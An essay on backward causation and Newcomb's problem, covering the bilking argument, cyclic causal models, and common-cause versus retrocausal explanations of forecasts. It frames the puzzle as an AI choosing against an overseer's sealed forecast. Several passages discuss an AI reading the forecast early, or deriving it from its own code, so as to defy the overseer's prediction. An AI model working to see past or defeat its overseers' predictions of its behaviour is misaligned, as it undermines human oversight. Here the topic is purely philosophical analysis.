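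Ben-Yami's *The impossibility of backwards causation* argues that the conditions under which Dummett thought it rational to believe in backward causation by agents instead support the view that it is impossible. The paper uses considerations that originated in discussions of special relativity.

### Earlier states that nobody can observe in time

Price credits Dummett with noticing that the bilking argument assumes that someone can find out about the earlier event in time. To reject this assumption, the chief in Dummett's example has to distrust witnesses. Price's proposal about quantum measurement offers a less awkward way to give up independent knowledge of the earlier event.

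Price imagines a country where the police question pairs of twins in separate rooms. They ask each twin one of three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. Twins always give the same answer when they get the same question, but only about 25% of the time when they get different ones.

The figure of 25% is surprisingly low. Suppose each pair of twins settles on a shared set of answers before the police choose the questions. If the set is "yes, yes, no", the twins agree when the police ask the first and second questions, but not when they ask the first and third or the second and third, so they agree in one case out of three. Every other set that mixes yes and no gives the same fraction, and a set with three identical answers always produces agreement. So whatever sets the twins choose, agreement should never fall below a third in the long run. Experiments on pairs of quantum particles that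 have interacted and then moved apart show the same pattern as the twins, with directions of measurement in place of questions.

One explanation is that the questions the police will ask influence the state the twins are in when they separate. To bilk, someone would have to discover that state before the questioning, then have the police ask questions that the state was supposed to rule out. But the only known way to discover the state is to question the twins, so the device a bilker needs may be physically impossible. If it is, the bilking argument does not apply. This does not show that the influence exists. Other explanations of the quantum experiments invoke faster-than-light influences, or a common cause behind the particles and the experimenters' choices.

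Price (2008), in *Toy Models for Retrocausality*, built a miniature world in which it is easy to check how a later choice restricts an earlier state. Lines of three types, A, B and C, meet in threes. At each meeting the lines must be all of one type or all of different types, and two all-alike meetings may not occur in a row. When an A line splits into two hidden lines, the hidden pair can be A and A, B and C, or C and B. Each hidden line then merges with an input line, whose type an experimenter chooses, to form an output line that the experimenter can read. If an experimenter chooses A, even after the split, the hidden pair cannot have been A and A, because that would put two all-alike meetings in a row.

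Nobody in this world can see the hidden lines directly, but a bilker could try to infer them from an output. If the left input is B, a left output of C shows that the hidden pair was A and A. The bilker therefore plans to choose A on the right whenever C appears on the left. Under that plan the rules exclude the A and A pair, so C never appears. Price checked the possible links from an output on one side to an input on the other and found that each left at least one permitted outcome. The model reproduces almost nothing of quantum mechanics, but it shows that influence on an earlier state can be consistent with free choice of inputs.

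Whether to call such influence causation is partly a question of terminology. According to *Disentangling the Quantum World* (2015), Dummett preferred to reserve "causation" for influence that runs from past to future, and proposed "quasi-causation" for control over the past.

Wood and Spekkens (2014), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, object that these explanations require fine-tuning. In the experiments, one experimenter's choice of measurement has no correlation with the other's result, so neither can use it to send a message. If the choice influenced the earlier state of the particles, and that state influenced the distant result, we would expect a correlation. A model can avoid it only if its parameters have special values that make the influence cancel out. Wood and Spekkens, who consider only models without causal loops, hold that an observed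 independence should follow from which variables influence which, rather than from such a coincidence. Almada, Ch'ng and colleagues (2015), in *Are Retrocausal Accounts of Entanglement Unnaturally Fine-Tuned?*, replied with an explicit model. When they varied its one free parameter, its predictions departed from quantum theory, but each of an experimenter's two possible results kept a probability of one half whatever the other experimenter chose. They traced this independence to a symmetry in the model, which gives a rotation of a particle's spin the same probability in either direction. They accept that imposing a symmetry is a form of fine-tuning, but consider it a natural one. The model cannot yet handle partially entangled particles, but it shows that the cancellation need not depend on precisely chosen parameter values.

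### The three beliefs and a sealed forecast

An AI facing an overseer's sealed forecast can hold both the belief about correlation and the belief about control. It knows that its choices and the overseer's forecasts nearly always match, and it can take one box or both. While the forecast is sealed, the AI cannot carry out anything like the chief's trials, because it doesn't know what the forecast is. Even if it wanted to prove the overseer wrong, it could only guess which choice would do so.

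The bilking argument is blocked only while the forecast stays secret from the AI. In the model that Almada and colleagues studied, a bilker who measured the particle's spin midway would change the experiment and therefore the spin, whereas lifting a card does not change what the overseer wrote on it. The AI could therefore, in principle, have independent knowledge of the forecast. If it opened the envelope early, it could run Dummett's trials by taking one box whenever the forecast was "both boxes".

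In this case, the reply that Dummett denied to the chief is reasonable. The overseer built its record on AIs that had not seen their forecasts, and it learned from examining this AI only what the AI does when it doesn't know the forecast. Seeing the card is a new input, and the record doesn't show how the AI will respond to it. The AI can therefore believe that the correlation holds only for choices made without knowing the forecast, while still accepting that someone could read the card.

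This restricted correlation does not show that the choice influences the forecast. The chief in Dummett's example reasons that dancing makes earlier bravery more probable and that he can dance if he chooses, so he has every motive to dance. An AI that follows EDT reasons in the same way about taking one box. But so could the son in Nozick's story, who can choose baseball and knows that baseball players are less likely to have inherited the gene. That correlation, too, could hold only among sons who have not been tested for the gene. Dummett noted that much depends on whether the earlier event has an ordinary causal explanation. The son's inheriting the gene has one, and so does the forecast, because the overseer based it on an examination of the AI. Price ties causation more closely to what an agent has reason to do, but keeping the forecast secret cannot settle whether that thesis about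 causation is correct.

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that a Newcomb problem can exist only if the agent making the choice lacks information about the causal factors behind the prediction, though other people may have it. This is because an agent who had the information could always choose to make the prediction false. Cavalcanti adds that a physical system could do this without any mysterious free will, by following a rule to do the opposite of any prediction it learns about.

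The condition explains what is wrong with a well-known argument for two-boxing. George Schlesinger imagined a well-wisher who can see into the closed box and would always advise the agent to take both boxes. It seems foolish to ignore a friend who knows more. Cavalcanti replies that the advice would be the same whether the box was full or empty, so it gives the agent no new information. That is correct, but a two-boxer can accept it, because the well-wisher was meant to show which act pays more given what is in the box, not to reveal the contents.

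For an AI, hiding the card may not be enough. Cavalcanti observes that predicting a program is not mysterious, since one can run another copy of it with the same inputs. An AI with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm might work out in advance what the overseer had forecast. In Cavalcanti's view, this would not make it better at Newcomb problems, because it would never be in one. However, an AI could not get this knowledge by running a complete copy of itself before every choice, since the copy would first have to run its own copy, and so on without end.

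Cavalcanti also describes a game, modelled on the quantum experiments, in which a player presses one of two buttons on a box to release one of two numbered marbles. The box seems to contain a correct prediction of which button the player will press. Opening the box destroys both marbles, and releasing one destroys the other, so the player can never learn the prediction and then defy it. Cavalcanti expects that any real Newcomb problem would look more like this game than like the medical examples. An overseer can keep an AI equally ignorant by sealing the prediction in an ordinary envelope, as long as the AI can neither open it nor work out what is inside.

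## When does acting against an earlier effect make a causal model inconsistent?

An AI that opens the envelope before choosing can do the opposite of what the overseer forecast. This would produce a contradiction if the AI's choice also caused the forecast. Writing the case as equations shows which assumptions lead to the contradiction.

### Three ways to set the choice

Let A be the AI's choice and F the overseer's forecast, where each is 1 for one box and 0 for both boxes. Suppose the choice causes the forecast and the forecast is never wrong, so F := A. In an ordinary run, the choice has its own equation, such as A := C, where C is the AI's predisposition. An intervention on the choice replaces that equation.

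A solution is a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. How many solutions there are depends on what replaces A := C:

- A := 1. The AI takes one box regardless. Then F must be 1, and there is one solution.
- A := F. The AI does what the card predicts. Both variables can be 1 or both can be 0, so there are two solutions.
- A := 1 − F. The AI does the opposite. If F is 1, then A is 0, but F := A requires F to be 0. If F is 0, then A is 1, and F would have to be 1. There is no solution.

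Setting A to a constant is the standard kind of intervention. It removes every arrow into A and adds none, so it can never introduce a cycle, as *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) points out. A := 1 − F is a conditional intervention, because the setting depends on the observed value of F. It adds an arrow from F to A, which is as ordinary as someone reading a card and acting on it. But the model already has a backward arrow from A to F, and the two arrows together form a cycle.

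A causal model can contain a cycle and still be consistent. A := F creates the same cycle as A := 1 − F but has two solutions, so we cannot tell from the graph alone whether a model is consistent. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of examples with ordinary numbers. The equations x := y and y := x hold for any two equal numbers, but if we change the first to x := y + 1, no numbers satisfy both.

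Cyclic models are common in economics, where the price of a product may depend on the quantity supplied and the quantity on the price. The equations describe the state in which the market settles. If they have no solution, the market never settles, and prices can keep moving. But the AI chooses once and the overseer writes one card, so neither value can keep changing, and if the equations for this case have no solution, no course of events fits them.

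### An imperfect forecast

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, but a small error rate does not make defiance consistent. Let N be a noise variable that is 1 with probability 1 − R and 0 otherwise. The forecast matches the choice when N is 0 (F := A) and is the opposite when N is 1 (F := 1 − A). Suppose R is 0.99 and the AI always does the opposite of the forecast (A := 1 − F).

With probability 99%, N is 0 and the equations are the same as before, with no solution. In the other 1% of cases, both equations require the forecast and the choice to differ, so there are two solutions, in which the AI either takes both boxes after a forecast that it would take one or takes one box after a forecast that it would take both.

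Bongers and colleagues prove that a model has a solution only if its equations can be solved for all noise values except a set with total probability zero. Here the equations can't be solved with probability 99%, so the model has no solution. We can't keep only the other 1%, because the probabilities of the noise are part of the model. If N were 1 in every run, the overseer would always be wrong, instead of wrong once in a hundred runs.

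Noise also creates a problem for an AI that does what the card predicts. When N is 0, A := F has two solutions, but when N is 1 it has none, so this AI's model has no solution overall with a 99% accurate forecast. It had too many solutions when the forecast was perfect.

The figure of 99% depends on how the errors arise. Suppose instead that the forecast copies the choice for 98% of noise values, is always "one box" for 1%, and is always "both boxes" for the last 1%. R is still 0.99 for either choice. The contrarian rule has no solution when the forecast copies the choice, so it now has none for 98% of noise values and exactly one for each of the remaining 2%. However the noise is arranged, an accuracy of R for both choices requires the forecast to copy the choice for at least a fraction 2R − 1 of noise values. The conflict therefore arises for any R above 0.5, if the AI's choice is what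 causes the overseer's forecasts to be right.

### The same rule with a common cause

In the common-cause model, the forecast copies the AI's predisposition (F := C), and so does the choice in 99 runs out of 100. If C is "one" half the time in both this model and the noisy model with the backward arrow, the two models give the same probabilities for A and F as long as nobody intervenes. We could therefore never learn which model is true by watching runs without interventions.

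If the AI follows the contrarian rule, its equation becomes A := 1 − F, which replaces the arrow from C to A with one from F to A. The arrows now run from C to F and from F to A, and none leads back, so we can work out the values in order. If C is 1, the forecast is 1 and the AI takes both boxes. If C is 0, the forecast is 0 and the AI takes one box. Each value of C gives exactly one solution, and the forecast is wrong in both. The overseer's accuracy falls from 99% to zero, but there is no contradiction.

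| New equation for A | F := A, never wrong | F := A, reversed for 1% of noise values | F := C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A := 1 | One solution | One solution for every noise value; forecast right 99% of the time | One solution for each C; forecast right half the time |
| A := F | Two solutions | Two for 99%, none for 1% | One solution for each C; forecast always right |
| A := 1 − F | No solution | None for 99%, two for 1% | One solution for each C; forecast always wrong |

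The result holds beyond this example. Bongers and colleagues show that any causal model without cycles has exactly one solution for almost every noise value. If every arrow runs forwards in time, an AI that responds only to earlier events cannot create a cycle, whatever rule it follows. The same is true in the transparent version, where a contrarian agent responds to the boxes instead of the card.

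An overseer could test this by letting a contrarian AI read its card. If the AI then does the opposite of what the card predicts, F := A is false in that set-up, as the common-cause model predicts. The test would not show that F := A is false when the card stays sealed. But a defender of the backward arrow would have to say that the arrow disappears whenever someone looks at the card, an exception the common-cause model does not need.

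### No solution and too many solutions

Unlike a contrarian, an AI that does what the card predicts can fit a consistent model even if its choice also causes the forecast. It takes one box because the card reads "one box", and the card reads "one box" because it takes one box. Taking both boxes would be just as consistent, and the equations do not determine which happens, or even how probable each outcome is.

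Baumeler and Tselentis (2020), in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, illustrate the information antinomy with a book. Someone wakes to find a book by the bed with the proof of a famous mathematical problem, and later travels back in time to leave it there. Nobody ever worked out the proof, and nothing explains why the book does not contain a different one. The grandfather antinomy, by contrast, has no solution. Their example is a robot that travels back in time and takes its younger self apart.

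They prove that people or other parties can intervene in a way that leaves no solution if and only if they can intervene in a way that leaves several. The proof assumes that the equations are deterministic, that each party may respond to what it observes by any rule, and that no cycle remains once we cut the arrows into the parties. Without this last condition, the model could contain a paradoxical loop that no party could influence.

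A contradiction can arise even if the forecast doesn't match the choice perfectly. Suppose that the overseer's card can read "one box", "both boxes" or "unsure", and that taking one box makes it read "one box", while taking both makes it read "unsure". The model is inconsistent if the AI takes both boxes when it sees "one box" and takes one box when it sees anything else. If the card reads "one box", the AI takes both, which makes the card read "unsure"; if the card reads anything else, the AI takes one, which makes the card read "one box". If the AI instead takes one box when it sees "one box" and both when it sees anything else, the model has two solutions: the card reads "one box" and the AI takes one, or the card reads "unsure" and the AI takes both.

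The same construction works whenever two choices would lead to different cards. So with a single party, both problems are absent only if the party's choice does not affect what it observes. If an AI can read its forecast and follow any rule, contradiction is ruled out only if the forecast does not depend on the AI's choice.

Baumeler and Tselentis show that a consistent model requires that no party can influence what it observes when the other parties' outputs are held fixed. Some cyclic arrangements of several parties meet this condition and have exactly one solution whatever the parties do, so neither antinomy rules out cycles in general. However, an overseer that just writes down a forecast caused by the AI's choice lets the AI influence what it observes, which violates the condition.

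The paper leaves open how far the result extends to models with chance, but suggests that it does if the model stays consistent without a special choice of probabilities. In the noisy model above, we can apply the theorem to each noise value separately. That is why, when N goes from 0 to 1, one of the contrarian and obedient rules loses its solutions and the other gains two.

One can also add a rule for choosing among solutions. In the physicist David Deutsch's model of time travel, the rule is to take an equal mixture of all the consistent solutions. The obedient AI would then take one box half the time. The model also gives an answer for the contrarian, because only the mixture has to be consistent, and an equal mixture of 0 and 1 stays the same when the AI reverses every value. But these are extra laws that are not part of the equations for the choice and the forecast. The contrarian's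 equations still have no solution in which the choice and the forecast each have a definite value.

### What keeps a cyclic model solvable?

A cyclic model can have exactly one solution and still lose it when someone intervenes. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables and three independent noise terms:

- x := y + e₁
- y := x + z + e₂
- z := −x + e₃

Here z cancels x in the equation for y, which leaves y = e₂ + e₃, and the other two values follow. Setting z to 1 removes an arrow and, with it, the cancellation. The first two equations then require e₁ + e₂ to equal −1, which has probability zero if the noise is normally distributed. So even a constant intervention can leave a cyclic model without a solution.

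Bongers and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a unique solution. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a group of variables if, for almost every noise value and any values of the variables outside the group, the group's equations have exactly one solution. They call a model simple if this holds for every group of its variables. A simple model still has a unique solution after any constant intervention, and the resulting model is also simple. Every acyclic model is simple, and so are some cyclic ones.

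For example, let a be the AI's probability of taking one box and f the overseer's written forecast of that probability. Suppose that f := a and that the AI responds with a := 1 − f. The only solution is a = f = 1/2. Fixing a at 0.8 gives f = 0.8, and fixing f at 0.3 gives a = 0.7. The model is simple even though it has a cycle.

However, this guarantee does not cover a bilker, because Bongers and colleagues define interventions as constant settings and leave changes of mechanism aside. Suppose the AI drops its gradual response and always takes one box when f is one half or less, and always takes both boxes otherwise. A forecast of one half or less then makes a equal to 1, so f must be 1. A higher forecast makes a equal to 0, so f must be 0. No forecast is therefore consistent with the rule.

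### What does the contradiction rule out?

The contradiction arises only if the choice determines the forecast (F := A), the AI can read the card before choosing, and the AI is free to follow A := 1 − F. These assumptions cannot all be true, but the contradiction does not show which one is false. In Dummett's trials, a believer must likewise give up one of three beliefs. Black rejected the backward arrow from A to F. Price would keep it in cases where nobody can observe the earlier event in time to act against it.

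A defender of the causal arrow from the choice to the earlier forecast could instead deny that anyone is free to intervene. *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) describes a condition that the philosopher James Woodward calls independent fixability. This condition fails when some combinations of values are impossible, so nobody can set the variables to them. For example, nobody can choose a rectangle's length, width and area independently. If a law of nature allowed only matching choices and forecasts, the contrarian rule would not be an available intervention.

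This reply weakens the case for the causal arrow it is meant to defend. When variables cannot be set independently, Woodward recommends treating an intervention as acting on the whole constrained set. Daniel Hausman goes further and argues that such variables depend on each other without either causing the other. If every intervention on the choice is also an intervention on the forecast, we lose the usual reason for drawing an arrow from one to the other.

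It is also easy to test whether an AI is free to intervene. An engineer could program the contrarian rule and try it on thousands of cards printed at random. If the AI does the opposite of what the card says every time, it is able to act against the forecast. To keep F := A, we would have to suppose that something disables the program only when the card comes from a real overseer. So when the AI can read the forecast, the backward arrow is the most doubtful of the three assumptions.

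### Rockets that always malfunction

A causal loop may also remain possible if the equations describe only what happens when all its parts work. Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, defends this view with an agent-free example from the philosopher John Earman. A rocket can fire a probe into its own past. Its program fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If A stands for the firing and F for the detection, the equations are F := A and A := 1 − F.

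The rocket seems to fire if and only if it does not fire. Ismael replies that firing leads to not firing through causes, and causes can fail. The probe may go off course, or the switch may jam. It follows from the description that something goes wrong every time. Ismael imagines 70 rockets, with technicians starting each one once a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. All of the roughly 417 million attempts would malfunction.

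Paul Horwich and Price argue that such loops may be logically possible but imply arbitrarily improbable coincidences, which they regard as the real objection to them. In the noisy model, a contrarian AI's equations have a solution only when N = 1, which has a probability of 1%. If 100 contrarian AIs each read a forecast caused by their own choice, N must be 1 in every case. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 1 in 10^200.

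Ismael sees no coincidence in the rockets' failures, since we selected those attempts by a description that includes failing. Nobody finds it mysterious that all of their unsuccessful attempts to phone their mother failed, even if each failed for a different reason. Ismael makes a similar point about Horwich's time traveller, who wants to kill "the child who lives at his old address". The traveller will succeed in some possible worlds if this means whichever child lives at a particular house, but if it means his own younger self, the description of the attempt already includes its failure.

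To strengthen the objection, Ismael adds a hazard button that overrides the safety switch. While a technician holds it down, the loop is broken and the rocket usually works. When the technician lets go, the loop is closed and some part always fails, even if the button is in another country and has no influence on the parts. The button's position is now correlated with the malfunctions, and we can describe the two separately.

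Ismael explains it as ordinary inference from an event to its necessary conditions. If the button is up and the rocket launches, something must have prevented the probe from activating the switch, because otherwise the rocket would not have launched. The conditions we infer this way normally lie in the past, but in a loop some of them lie in the future. We can therefore be certain that a launch will fail even though nothing that has happened so far makes it fail.

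This makes the story consistent, but it no longer fits the structural model. An intervention leaves the other equations and the noise probabilities unchanged. In Ismael's story, malfunctions are rare while the button is down and certain while it is up. The probability of the noise therefore depends on the button's position, though the two are supposed to be unrelated, so no model with independent noise of fixed probability can describe these rockets.

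The dispute with Horwich and Price then depends on whether failure rates from ordinary chains of events apply to loops. If engineers know that their rockets fail 1% of the time, and someone offers to send the probes into the past, they have good reason to expect that the probes will not get there, because a hundred malfunctions in a row would be far more surprising. Ismael could answer that the 1% comes from rockets outside loops and is not evidence about rockets inside them. That may be right, but the engineers have no other evidence. Horwich and Price are therefore right to expect that the probes will not arrive, even if Ismael is right that an endless run of malfunctions contains no contradiction.

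Ismael suspects that the bilking argument persuades people partly because of a feeling about freedom. When people say "I can bilk", they seem to mean more than that nothing so far prevents it. But free action faces this difficulty in any universe where facts about the future already hold, with or without loops. Loops make the difficulty harder to ignore because they allow someone to know in advance that they will fail.

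### Mellor's argument from frequencies

Hugh Mellor tried to show that causal loops are impossible even when nobody sets out to defeat them and every link is a matter of chance. *Causal Loops and the Independence of Causal Facts* (Dowe 2001) illustrates the argument with an atom near a wormhole. The atom may absorb a photon and may emit one a moment later. An emitted photon can pass through the wormhole and arrive in time for the atom to absorb it.

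Suppose there are 20 million trials, with an absorption in 10 million of them, and the chance of an emission is 0.6 after an absorption and 0.2 otherwise. There should be about 6 million + 2 million = 8 million emissions. Suppose also that the chance of an earlier absorption is 0.5 if there is an emission and 0.25 otherwise. The 8 million trials with an emission should then include about 4 million absorptions, and the 12 million without one should include about 3 million. That makes 7 million absorptions, but we started with 10 million. Mellor held that causal facts are independent of one another, so if causal loops were possible, any such chances could occur together. Since some combinations give inconsistent frequencies, Mellor concluded that causal loops are impossible.

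Dowe replies that we cannot choose how often absorption occurs in a loop, because absorption is also an effect. With these four chances, it must occur in a third of the trials. If absorption occurs in 10 million of 30 million trials, there are 6 million + 4 million = 10 million emissions, which result in 5 million + 5 million = 10 million absorptions.

The totals now agree, but Dowe's numbers contain another inconsistency. Both events occur in 6 million trials if 60% of the 10 million absorptions are accompanied by an emission, but in only 5 million if 50% of the 10 million emissions are accompanied by an absorption. If chances must match frequencies, these four chances are inconsistent at any starting frequency. When an absorption occurs in a third of the trials and the forward chances are 0.6 and 0.2, the backward chances must also be 0.6 and 0.2. A defender of loops therefore has to reject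 more than Dowe does, and hold either that the chances around a loop constrain one another or that they need not match the frequencies there. Mellor's independence assumption is plausible for chains that never return to their starting point, but applying it to loops assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

In an earlier version of the argument, Mellor imagined a world with equal numbers of four kinds of chain, arranged so that one event was as common with the other as without it. By Mellor's definition, a cause makes its effect more likely, so neither event could cause the other. Faye makes a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Mellor stipulated the equal numbers without proving that every world with a loop must have them. In Faye's counterexample, two kinds of event occur together with probability 0.7, each occurs alone with probability 0.1,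 and neither occurs with probability 0.1. Each event then has probability 7/8 given the other and 1/2 without it, so each raises the probability of the other, and the frequencies are consistent.

This refutes the claim that two events can't raise each other's probability without contradiction, but it doesn't show that there is a causal loop. Whenever one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. In the common-cause model, a forecast of "one box" raises the probability that the AI takes one box from 1% to 99%, and the choice does the same for the forecast, although neither causes the other.

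Faye also denies that ruling out causal loops would rule out backward causation. Mellor assumes in his argument that the forward and backward parts of the loop consist of the same kinds of process under the same laws. That may be true of time travel but need not be true of other backward causes. If the overseer's card stays sealed, the equation F := A, which makes the forecast depend on the choice, adds a backward arrow but no loop, because the forecast has no effect on the choice.

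## Is the overseer's forecast an effect of the AI's choice?

When the card is sealed, logic alone does not determine whether the AI's choice causes the forecast. Most causal decision theorists think it does not, because the choice and the forecast share an earlier cause. Other writers hold that the choice in effect causes the forecast, that both depend on the same computation, or that the problem is not specified well enough to have an answer.

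### Forecasting from the habits of a group

Neal argues for a common cause by describing a forecaster that a rich, unscrupulous person could set up today. It sorts people into groups and finds out how often each group's members take one box. An overseer could do the same with AIs, for example by sorting them by who trained them and what work they have done.

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. If the forecaster always predicts the majority choice of a person's group, it is right about 73% of those who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To be equally accurate for both choices, it must make some forecasts at random. The highest equal accuracy it can reach with these groups is 77%, by forecasting "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger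 one.

Two other examples have maximum accuracies of 70.7% and 94.1%. In the second, everyone who takes one box belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The forecaster predicts "one box" for 94% of that group, even though 60% of its members take both boxes.

Neal invented all these numbers to show how the arithmetic works. The only figures from real choices come from an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who gave 40 people a Newcomb problem after several dozen questions about a different game. They found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Shafir and Tversky had chosen the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. But it could lose most of its advantage over chance and still be accurate enough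 for EDT and CDT to disagree, which they do at any accuracy above 50.05%.

A forecaster of this kind creates a Newcomb problem only if the people it forecasts don't know enough to work out its forecast. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before she chooses. An AI is in the same position if it knows which group it belongs to and how often the overseer forecasts "one box" for that group.

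If the AI does not know its group, its choice remains evidence about the card, and it should think the forecast is right with probability R whichever act it chooses. Partial knowledge can shift that probability. Suppose R is 0.7, there are two groups, and the AI has no idea how either tends to choose. It should think the forecast is 63% likely to be right if it knows it belongs to the group with 20% of the population, and 72% likely if it knows it belongs to the group with the other 80%.

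The AI's choice never influences the card. The overseer bases the forecast on the past choices of other AIs, and the card tends to match this AI's choice because whatever makes AIs of that kind choose alike also affects this one. Sjölander requires a causal model to include every common cause of two variables as a variable of its own. A modeller who draws no arrow between the forecast and the choice must therefore suppose that they share an earlier cause, though the overseer can forecast well without knowing what it is.

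### Why a common cause favours taking both boxes

Neal introduces Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. If the lesion works by producing an urge that people notice, supporters of EDT can agree too, for the reason Eells gave.

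Neal then changes the example so that this defence no longer works. Everybody has the same urge and the same beliefs, and the lesion influences which decision rule people follow, so the first sign of the lesion is the decision itself. Neal still thinks people should smoke, because abstaining will not remove a lesion, but concedes that this is an intuitive judgement and that a supporter of EDT might abstain. The altered example is closer to the overseer's case, since an overseer who reads an AI's weights is presumably trying to find out how it decides.

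The next step is a version of Newcomb's problem with a single forecast for everybody. Suppose the overseer has found out what share of a population of AIs take one box, and the AIs know only that it is either 80% or 20%. If it is 80%, the overseer puts a million in every closed box. If it is 20%, the overseer leaves them all empty. An AI that thinks the two figures equally likely, and considers itself typical, should treat its own choice as a sample of one. If it takes one box, the probability that the share is 80% is

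(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If an AI takes both boxes, the probability that its closed box contains the million is 0.2. The expected payoffs under EDT are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so EDT recommends one box. Yet every AI in the population finds the same amount in its closed box, and those that take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those that take one. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice here by pointing out that they end up richer. They expect the million only because each treats its own choice as evidence of what most of the others will do.

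Neal argues that the ordinary problem differs only in that the common causes are more numerous and harder to identify. For people, they might include genes, schooling or a widely read book, and for AIs they might include shared training data. Taking both boxes is better whichever of these is the cause, so Neal concludes that it is also better when the cause is unknown.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this kind of inference. An agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the agent learns about the common cause. Ahmed therefore treats the situations before and after as different problems, and the right choice in one need not be right in the other. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to refute EDT without assuming that only causal influence matters. But Ahmed and Neal disagree about what to choose, and a supporter of EDT can take one box without claiming that the choice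 causes the forecast.

### Letting an outside coin choose

An experiment could distinguish a common cause from backward causation. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, imagines assigning people at random to take one box or both. With an overseer and an AI, it would go like this:

1. The overseer examines the AI, records a forecast and seals the card.
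2. Someone outside the overseer's reach tosses a fair coin.
3. The AI takes one box if the coin lands heads and both boxes if it lands tails.
4. The experimenters open the card and see whether it matches.

If the choice causes the forecast and R is 0.99, the card still matches the choice 99% of the time, because the card depends on what the AI does, not why. If a common cause explains the overseer's record, the coin breaks the link between that cause and the choice, so the card matches half the time, whatever mixture of forecasts the overseer writes. For example, if 80% of the cards read "one box", the share of matches is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

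Twenty trials would nearly always be enough to distinguish backward causation from a common cause. Backward causation should produce about 20 matches and a common cause about 10. A common cause would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 experiments. Price supposes that a seer would pass the test, but expects any forecaster much like real ones to "fail dismally" when choices are random. An overseer with only weights and logs has no information about a future coin toss, so its forecasts should do no better than chance.

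The overseer must not be able to predict the coin toss. Suppose the coin is a computer's random-number generator, which calculates its results from a starting number called a seed. An overseer who knows the seed can work out the toss in advance and write the matching forecast. The cards would then match the choices as often as they would if causation ran backwards, but all the causation would run forwards, with the seed as a new common cause of the card and the choice.

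Neal mentions subtler ways this could happen. A forecaster that simulates people in detail might also simulate the coins in the room with them. It might even foresee the result of a mental substitute for a coin toss, such as taking one box if the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. The experimenters must also keep whoever tosses the coin from learning what is written on the card, or the forecast could influence the toss.

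A believer in backward causation could object that an AI does not really choose when it follows a coin. But Price treats following a coin as just another way of deciding. And if only choices made without a coin cause forecasts, as the objection implies, then backward causation and a common cause predict the same results in every trial, so the results give no reason to believe in backward causation.

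### Does the order of events settle the matter?

Sjölander leaves out the arrow from choice to forecast because the forecast comes first. If this means that such an arrow is logically impossible, the modelling framework does not support that claim. The definition of a structural causal model does not mention time, and F := A is a legitimate equation. The rule that causes come before their effects is an additional assumption, which defenders of backward causation reject.

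Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, argue that causal decision theorists cannot simply adopt the rule. They start from a 1954 example in which Dummett imagined discovering that if he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contained a bill, and finding no ordinary explanation. He thought it would then be rational to keep saying it. He did not yet call this causation, because he held that a cause starts a process that leads to its later effects. By 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation.

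Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Causal decision theorists who define causes as never later than their effects must say that Dummett is wasting his money. But that definition gives someone who wants fewer bills no reason to care about causation in that sense. Causal decision theorists could instead define a cause as whatever it is rational to use as a means to an end. But then they would have to know whether paying for the "Click!" is rational before they could say whether it is a cause, so they could no longer use causal decision theory to work out what is rational.

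Two-boxers usually reply that Dummett would have received the same letter if he hadn't said "Click!", and would have saved tuppence. Price and Liu answer that this assumes the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that saying it influences the post will say that the envelope would otherwise have contained a bill.

The dilemma is a good argument against settling the question by definition, but it has less force when there is other evidence about what works. Price and Liu accept that such evidence sometimes exists, since in the lesion example people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it just as often as smokers. For an overseer, the coin test could provide such evidence. If the forecasts stop matching the choice when a coin sets it, we can conclude without any premise about time that taking one box does not help to fill it. If they still match, the rule that causes come before their effects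 is a poor reason to keep taking both boxes.

### When would the choice count as a cause?

In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998), Schmidt tried to show that a nearly perfect forecast is possible in a world with ordinary physics. He imagines tiny beings who measure the particles in a player's body so precisely that they can calculate what the player will choose. Every physical process runs forwards in time, but Schmidt thinks the case is best regarded as backward causation. Neal replies that it contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense, and that Schmidt's player has only a minute to decide, far too little time to think the problem through.

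The coin test supports Neal. The beings calculate the choice from an earlier state of the particles, so that state is a common cause of both their forecast and the choice. If the choice depended on a coin outside the region they had measured, they would be wrong half the time. They could predict a coin inside that region, but only in the way that an overseer who knows the seed can.

Price reaches a conclusion similar to Schmidt's, but by tying causation to deliberation. In Price's account, an event depends causally on an act if an ideal reasoner deciding whether to perform the act would treat the act as evidence about the event. Causes are therefore relevant to choice by definition, and CDT and EDT never conflict.

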